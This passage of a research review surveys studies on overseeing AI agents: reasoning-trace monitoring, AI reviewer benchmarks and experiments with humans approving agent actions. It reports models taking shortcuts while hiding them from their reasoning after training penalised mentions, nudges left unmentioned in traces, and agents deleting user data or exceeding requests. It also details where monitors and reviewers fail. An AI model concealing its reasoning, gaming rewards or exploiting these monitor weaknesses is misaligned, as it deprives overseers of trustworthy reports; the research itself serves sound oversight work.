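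- In coding tasks, a remark might raise an ethical concern about the software library the model would otherwise have chosen.

The reviewer read the trace and knew which nudge to look for. The table shows how often it detected the nudge in cases where the model's answer had changed. In the last column, the model also had developer instructions to concentrate on relevant factors.

| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with instructions to focus |
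|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for the seventh | Not tested |
| Choice of code library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

The reviewer usually caught the explicit nudges, because the models wrote about the instruction in their traces despite being told to hide it. With implicit nudges, detection fell by 46 percentage points for everyday choices and 41 for the multiple-choice questions. It barely fell in the coding tasks, so traces can be very informative about implicit influences too. But an overseer can't assume that traces will be informative in one kind of task because they were in another.

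The result in the last column is the more worrying one for developers. A company might well tell its model to judge job applicants on substance and ignore irrelevant details. For everyday choices, such an instruction hardly reduced how often the nudge changed the answer, but it cut detection from 16 to 5 percent. An overseer reading those traces would see more relevant reasoning and might wrongly conclude that the instruction had worked.

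Korbak and colleagues' point about working memory suggests that detection should improve when a model has to reason in writing to be influenced. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this by splitting a nudge into a chain of facts. For example, the model might learn that an airline operates under another company's licence, that this company uses a certain contractor, and that the contractor was fined for withholding overtime pay. To act on the fine, the model had to connect it to the airline. On everyday choices, this raised the reviewer's detection rate from 12 to 51 percent for the nudges they could rewrite in this way. Two of the most capable models needed chains of 15 steps, compared with 6 for the others, so this protection may weaken as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

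The experiment has some limits. For three of the seven models, the reviewer could read only a summary of the trace, because their developer doesn't release the original. The reviewer was itself a language model, though it agreed with human judges in 88 percent of 120 sampled cases. A better reviewer might find influences that this one missed.

The researchers learned about the influence by running each task again without the nudge, and an overseer could do the same. If she deletes the remark about Mercury and the patient's urgency rating changes, she has good reason to reject the rating, whatever the trace contains. She would have to guess which detail to delete, and might need several runs because a model's ratings vary. But she would learn a short fact that is missing from both the action and the model's account of it.

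Training can also make traces less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. The run penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, and the penalty also applied to its written reasoning. Over the run, words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

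If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are a fair measure of how many the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests the penalty was responsible. An overseer who judged the model by its reasoning traces would have thought it was improving.

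A trace can also mislead a reviewer if it contains a justification for the action. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that a small reviewer sometimes approved a rule violation after reading the model's justification, though it had flagged the same violation when it saw only the answer. A stronger reviewer rarely made this mistake.

### Judging a conclusion and judging an argument

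An overseer might hope that a reviewer given both the full reasoning and a reliable fact about the result would use each to check the other. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Three models each attempted 79 physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and numbered the steps of their reasoning. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but an error in the reasoning. Eight AI reviewers then judged whether each solution contained an error, first without the correct answer and then with it.

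The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions a reviewer flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Knowing the answer raised the average from 0.637 to 0.796. The improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where reviewers flagged another 30 percent of them. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a hidden error, they flagged 8 percentage points fewer. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so there is no evidence that the answer helped reviewers find these hidden errors.

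Flagging a solution whenever its answer differs from the correct one, without reading the reasoning, scores 0.888 on these problems, which is better than the reviewers' average. An overseer who cares only about the conclusion, and knows it is wrong, doesn't need to read the reasoning.

The rule would pass all 24 hidden errors, but most wouldn't have mattered to such an overseer. Eight were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that didn't affect the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for the correct answer. In one, the model had to say whether a mute lowers a violin's resonance frequency. It correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is the wrong quantity. Someone who wanted to use the same argument on another instrument would need to know about the error, and learning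 that the answer was right wouldn't reveal it.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the reviewers false information about the answer while leaving the solutions unchanged. When told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the reviewers flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when told the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 cases, reviewers had earlier identified the first error exactly, but they passed the solution in 98 of those cases after being told that the wrong answer was correct.

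The opposite lie was about as effective. Reviewers flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often when told that the answer was wrong than when told the truth. In 83 percent of these additional cases, they reported a nonexistent error in the middle of the reasoning.

Many of these reviewers followed the false statement about the result even though they had all the reasoning in front of them. This is a serious problem for the idea that an overseer can use the full account to guard against a bad summary. Following the statement can be sensible if its source is usually right, but then the reviewer provides much less of an independent check than it seems to. Even respectable sources make mistakes; the researchers looked closely at 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

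A cautious overseer could ask the reviewer to judge the reasoning before it learns the correct answer, and keep that first verdict. In the experiment, reviewers that learned the correct answer only after giving a verdict then flagged 94 percent of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed. But they also withdrew some correct objections to solutions with right answers, so the revised verdict may omit information that the first one contained.

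### Finding the facts in a long record

A few facts may be enough to rule on an action, but someone has to find them first. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models could find such facts in software projects. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each. In one part, the researchers delete requirements from a task's instructions, and the reviewer has to identify the choices in the program that the instructions no longer specify. In another, they make small changes to the program that contradict the instructions but still pass the existing tests. For example, a program that should accept only exact matches might now accept answers with a similar meaning.

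The remaining part uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The reviewer sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision the user should have checked. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session deleted saved data that the user had wanted to keep. The reviewers only flag decisions for a person, so this task doesn't show how well they would permit or block actions. But it resembles writing a good short report, because the reviewer has to pick out what would matter to the user.

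The reviewers found at least one key piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of sessions, depending on the model. Sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens, or fragments of words. For three models that the researchers examined in more detail, the average rate fell from 67 percent in the shortest third of sessions to 42 percent in the longest third. This drop is consistent with irrelevant material distracting reviewers, though longer sessions may be harder for other reasons too.

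Sun and colleagues then reorganized the same records with a program that follows fixed rules. It grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed it, separated the current task from earlier ones, and kept references to the original entries. All eight models found the evidence more often, and in the longest sessions the average for the three models rose by 11 percentage points. The program added no new information, so an ideal reader would have gained nothing from it. The improvement therefore measures how much evidence the reviewers had missed by reading the original records poorly.

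With the reorganized records, one model found key evidence more often but described the decision slightly less accurately. A reviewer may therefore pass the right log entries to an overseer and still misstate why they matter.

### Reviews before an irreversible action

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested AI reviewers on agents working in a simulated back office for an online shop, where the agents handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email to a customer, the reviewer saw the run so far and the agent's proposed action. It could allow the action or replace it with another, but it could replace only one action per run. Five reviewers each saw 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success, without knowing which were which.

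To test whether a replacement action helped, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment before the agent's original action. They had the agent continue from there five times with the replacement and five times with the original, then compared the success rates. They also subtracted 5 percentage points from a reviewer's score on a run whenever the reviewer stepped in, as a penalty for interrupting.

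| Reviewer | Stepped in on failing runs | Stepped in on successful runs | Gain on failing runs (points) | Overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 | 18.1 |

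The reviewers stepped in on nearly all the failing runs and few of the successful ones, but this raised the agent's success rate by less than half. An overseer who only had to permit or block would presumably need less information than these reviewers, because noticing that something is wrong is easier than knowing how to fix it, though the experiment doesn't test this directly. A reviewer had an average of 17 chances to step in during a run, and it may sometimes have stepped in before a harmless action.

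Most of the successful runs came from a stronger agent than the failing ones, so the reviewers might have been responding to that agent's style instead of judging its work. Canale and Soulis checked this by adding six successful runs by weaker agents. The reviewers stepped in even less often on these than on the stronger agent's successes, so they were probably judging the work.

Many failures came from information the agent had never looked up, such as a memo that changed the promised delivery dates, so no summary of the agent's knowledge could have included it. The reviewer could still help by making the agent read the memo before it issued the refund. GPT-6.1 Sol did this in 81 percent of its interventions on failing runs, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other reviewers, but it produced the smallest gain. It often stepped in early, and the agent could then read the document and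 still make the same mistake later.

Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it saw the whole run afterwards and knew the run had failed, compared with 30.6 points when it made them during the run. The other three reviewers that took both tests showed no clear difference. So at least for Sol, part of the difficulty was knowing when a missing fact was about to matter.

A reviewer doesn't always need to know the missing fact. The hardest tasks put some of the information in images, such as a photographed form with a handwritten correction. In 17 of the 33 failures on these tasks, the agent had never opened an attachment. Two of the models that later diagnosed these runs could read only text. They did about as well as the others because the best correction was often just to make the agent open the image.

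## Experiments with human reviewers

Well before AI agents began asking for permission, researchers were testing whether people decide better with a few facts or with an explanation. In a typical experiment, participants see a case, such as a loan application, and an AI's prediction about it, then make the final decision. Some get only the prediction. Others also get a confidence score, which is an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right, or an explanation, which usually shows how strongly each detail of the case influenced the prediction.

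Researchers hoped that people who saw an AI's reasons would follow it when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared confidence scores with explanations in a task where people predicted incomes. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used apartment prices to test whether people notice a model's errors more readily when they can see how it works. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists both studies among the many in which a person given an AI's explanations did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

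In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people judging the tone of reviews or answering logic questions did better with an AI's help than they or the AI did alone, even when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) re-analysed the data on book and beer reviews, which covered four kinds of explanation. Adding an explanation changed people's accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and explanations written by experts made no measurable difference.

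A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that, on average, a person working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and that explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions. The results of *Engaging with AI* (2025) also support the shorter report. People who saw the AI's confidence relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while detailed explanations barely changed their reliance.

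### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld account for these results by arguing that an explanation helps someone decide to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, she can only trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check it in seconds, and she has to solve only the mazes where the AI was wrong.

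Most explanations in the earlier experiments described how the AI had reached its answer, which is much harder to use. An AI might call a film review positive and highlight the words "wowed me" and "promising beginning". Those words are plausible grounds for the answer, but the review could still end by calling the film terrible. If the grounds are obviously bad, the answer may still be right, and the reader has to start over.

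Fok and Weld compiled results for 29 tasks. In all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true without explanations. The difference is large, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and the five successes include puzzles and factual questions whose answers are unusually easy to check.

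An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can tell when it is right. In one example, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right only 10 percent of the time, but people can always recognize its correct answers. A person who sorts half the images correctly without help would accept those answers and sort the rest themselves, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 percent.

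The evidence needed to verify a claim depends on the claim. A path through a maze proves that a way out exists, but not that the path is the shortest of three ways out. To check that, the reader would need the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, a list of the files a program will delete lets an overseer check that they are all temporary, but not that deleting them is the best way to free up space.

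Guo, Ustun and Hullman dispute the thesis. They prove that an explanation computed from the facts of a case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both, so any benefit must come from helping real people use that information better. An explanation could do that without verifying anything, for instance by showing people that the AI is unreliable, so that they rely on their own knowledge.

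Their re-analysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews provides some support. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8, though neither kind of explanation lets a reader verify that a review is fake. But highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, so much of the benefit probably didn't come from the explanations' content. Any display may have made people more willing to follow the AI, which was better at the task than they were.

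The proof about ideal reasoners also applies to few overseers of agents. Someone asked to approve a command often hasn't seen the files it affects, so an explanation that mentions those files can give her new facts.

### Measuring the information people leave unused

Counting how often people followed an AI that turned out to be wrong is an unfair way to judge whether they use their information well. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the same decision counts as good in one case and bad in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

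In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead compare people's performance with the best anyone could have achieved with the available information. Their method uses the same measure of the value of information as the off-switch calculations.

1. Collect a set of past cases, with the facts of each case, the person's decision and the true outcome.
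2. Estimate the best expected payoff for an ideal decision-maker who knows the person's decision but not the facts.
3. Estimate it again for an ideal decision-maker who also knows one particular fact.

The difference between the two payoffs is how much of that fact's value the person's decisions leave unused. In the warehouse, listening for a creak was worth about 41 to the operator. If she permits every pick, her decisions reveal nothing about the creak, so the full 41 is unused. If she blocks whenever she hears a creak, her decisions reveal it, and the unused value is zero.

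An operator who got this backwards and blocked only when the shelf was silent would also have an unused value of zero, because an ideal observer could reverse her decisions. So the measure identifies facts that people overlooked, but doesn't show whether they drew the right conclusion from the facts they noticed.

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15 percent. After people saw the AI's prediction, their judgements still contained only about 30 percent, so they failed to use much of the information in it.

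*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of the measure to find which features of the videos people overlooked. A flickering face had the largest unused information value for people and the smallest for the AI. A report for these reviewers might therefore be more useful if it mentioned the flicker and left out features they already notice.

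Guo, Wu and colleagues tested explanations of this kind with 421 people who estimated the prices of houses. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that the AI could learn something from them that people couldn't. Participants guessed alone, then revised their guesses after seeing the AI's prediction. One group saw only the prediction, and another also saw how many dollars each fact had added to or subtracted from it. A third group saw the same amounts, with highlights on the facts that gave the AI useful information missing from typical human guesses.

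| What came with the AI's prediction | Fall in average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 |
| Effect of each fact on the prediction | 5.9 |
| The same, with highlights | 6.9 |

The ordinary explanation was no better than the bare prediction, but the highlights lowered the error by about one more point. With a second AI that was about equally accurate but hadn't seen the disguised facts, the highlights gave no such advantage, and the error fell by only 5.3 points. Since nobody could interpret "Feature X", the highlights may mainly have told people when to trust the prediction. The researchers built this gap in people's knowledge into the task, but to find out what a real overseer tends to miss, a designer would first need records of her unaided decisions.

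### Showing people an AI's reasoning

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested what happens when the person also knows something the AI doesn't, as the overseer does in the File Deletion Game. 752 people decided which job candidates to hire, with advice from a Google reasoning model. For the first 20 candidates, the person and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the person also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others, and knew the AI couldn't see it.

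Everyone first made a decision alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. One group saw only the recommendation. The other groups also saw a tidied-up version of the model's reasoning, containing either one line of argument or three.

| | Recommendation only | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
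| Agreed with the AI, extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even when they knew it lacked the most important fact, and they gained less from having that fact themselves. Shortening the reasoning made little difference. An overseer may therefore be better off with facts she can combine with her own than with an argument for a recommendation, even a short one.

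The last row compares the second 20 candidates with the first 20. Reasoning slightly improved decisions on the first 20, where following the AI was usually wise, so the smaller gain is partly due to a better starting point. The reasoning also used only ratings and past hiring decisions that the participants could see, so an ideal reader would have learned nothing from it. The experiment therefore measures how persuasive reasoning can be, but not how useful it is when it reveals a new fact.

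People may still want the reasoning so they can look for mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people saw solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. The solutions came in six formats, from a bare answer to a plan followed by its execution. The researchers planted a single error in some solutions and asked people to find it.

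Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found errors more easily in plain step-by-step reasoning. They wrongly flagged correct solutions more often in the formats they preferred, and tended to trust those formats highly and be less willing to check them. A developer who chose a format based on users' preferences would probably choose one that is worse for checking solutions.

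The records of real agents are much longer than these solutions. Across the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they read long lists of an agent's steps. Summaries were easier to read but could hide errors. The researchers then designed a display that let people navigate from the task's requirements to the relevant steps. The display made people more confident, with the largest increase when they were wrong.

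### What people see before they approve an action

Hossain and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that varied what people saw before permitting or blocking an agent's action. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four displays to rule on six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions. In some of the requests that broke instructions, as in the invoice example, the problem was in earlier steps.

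| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

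Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The statement of the consequence seems to have helped further, although an ideal reader could have worked out everything in it from the log. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range is from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. People also decided about five seconds faster when they had the statement.

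This is some evidence for reporting consequences, but weaker evidence for reporting them alone, because the last display also included the events. Neither the short statement nor the log contained the agent's reasoning, since both came from a separate monitor that recorded what the agent had done. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. One sentence may have been too short to explain the chain.

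Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than most developers would see. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and approval rates stayed the same, reviewers who saw the log instead of the short description would block about 185 more harmless requests for each additional unsafe one they stopped. This estimate is rough because it rests on a difference of only five harmless approvals out of 120. At 100 requests a day, reading the logs would also take an extra 37 minutes daily.

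Giving people access to all the evidence may not be enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected its output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A suggestion of what to test would help such an overseer more than a longer record of the agent's work.

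### Attention and approval fatigue

An overseer can also miss an obvious danger. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study it published in August 2026. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked it. The automated check in Claude Code blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

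The testers and the automated check both caught 137 of the dangerous commands and both missed 110. The testers caught only six that the automated check had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. At least for commands like these, having a person approve each step would have added almost nothing to the automated check.

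About 17 percent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people. Still, fatigue or habit is the most natural explanation, and the automated check showed no such decline.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a dangerous command could not harm anything of theirs. Developers might look more carefully at a command that could delete their own work, though they might also be busier. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for, which could have made them either more careful or more confident that nothing could go wrong.

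The study also can't show which information would have helped, because it didn't vary what the testers saw. The commands were clearly dangerous, so many testers probably had enough information to block them but didn't use it. If so, a more detailed prompt might not have helped, but a blunt statement such as "This deletes the production database" might have caught their attention.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used the automated check. Users had chosen between the two methods themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of tasks.

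Claude Code users reject 3 percent of requests to take a single action but 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. This fits Tong's suggestion that requests should be rare enough to be informative, and a plan may also be easier to compare with what the user wanted. But users can reject a plan just to ask for a change, so the higher rate doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans.

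In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), approval rates varied widely even though everyone saw the same descriptions of the actions. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. One group approved every action individually. A second group decided only on the actions an AI reviewer passed on to them, which included all seven that went too far. A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

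The first group blocked 60 percent of the seven actions, the second 54 percent and the third 40 percent. The rules did little harm, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. But when the assistant asked, the third group approved 67 percent of these actions, compared with 40 percent in the first group. The experiment doesn't establish why, and the comparison isn't fully random because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the third group.

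A user may want an action that goes beyond the request. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They evidently distinguished between the consequences of these actions, and some of their approvals may have been correct by their own values.

### What practitioners want to see

Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. In the 115-person survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70 percent said they pay close attention to permissions and 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer interviewed for the study described reading nothing when three hours were left before a deadline.

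They do seem to focus on the requests that matter most. About 77 percent said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. This would be a sensible use of limited attention if the prompt makes such requests easy to recognize.

When asked what they wanted from these tools, 58 percent of respondents chose lasting records or audit logs, 56 percent finer control over permissions and resources, 48 percent more transparency about the agent's activity, and 46 percent a clearer view of what it had accessed. Two thirds already check an agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps, but 42 percent sometimes skip the reasoning or stop reading it early because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. So people who want records wouldn't necessarily read them before every decision. They could also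 use a log afterwards to work out what went wrong. The researchers themselves proposed showing in each prompt whether an action can be undone, based on how interviewees described their decisions.

A ruling can also give the agent too little information. After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected those refusals. "Block" could have meant that the agent should find another way or abandon the whole approach. The researchers suggest that permission systems let users specify which they mean.
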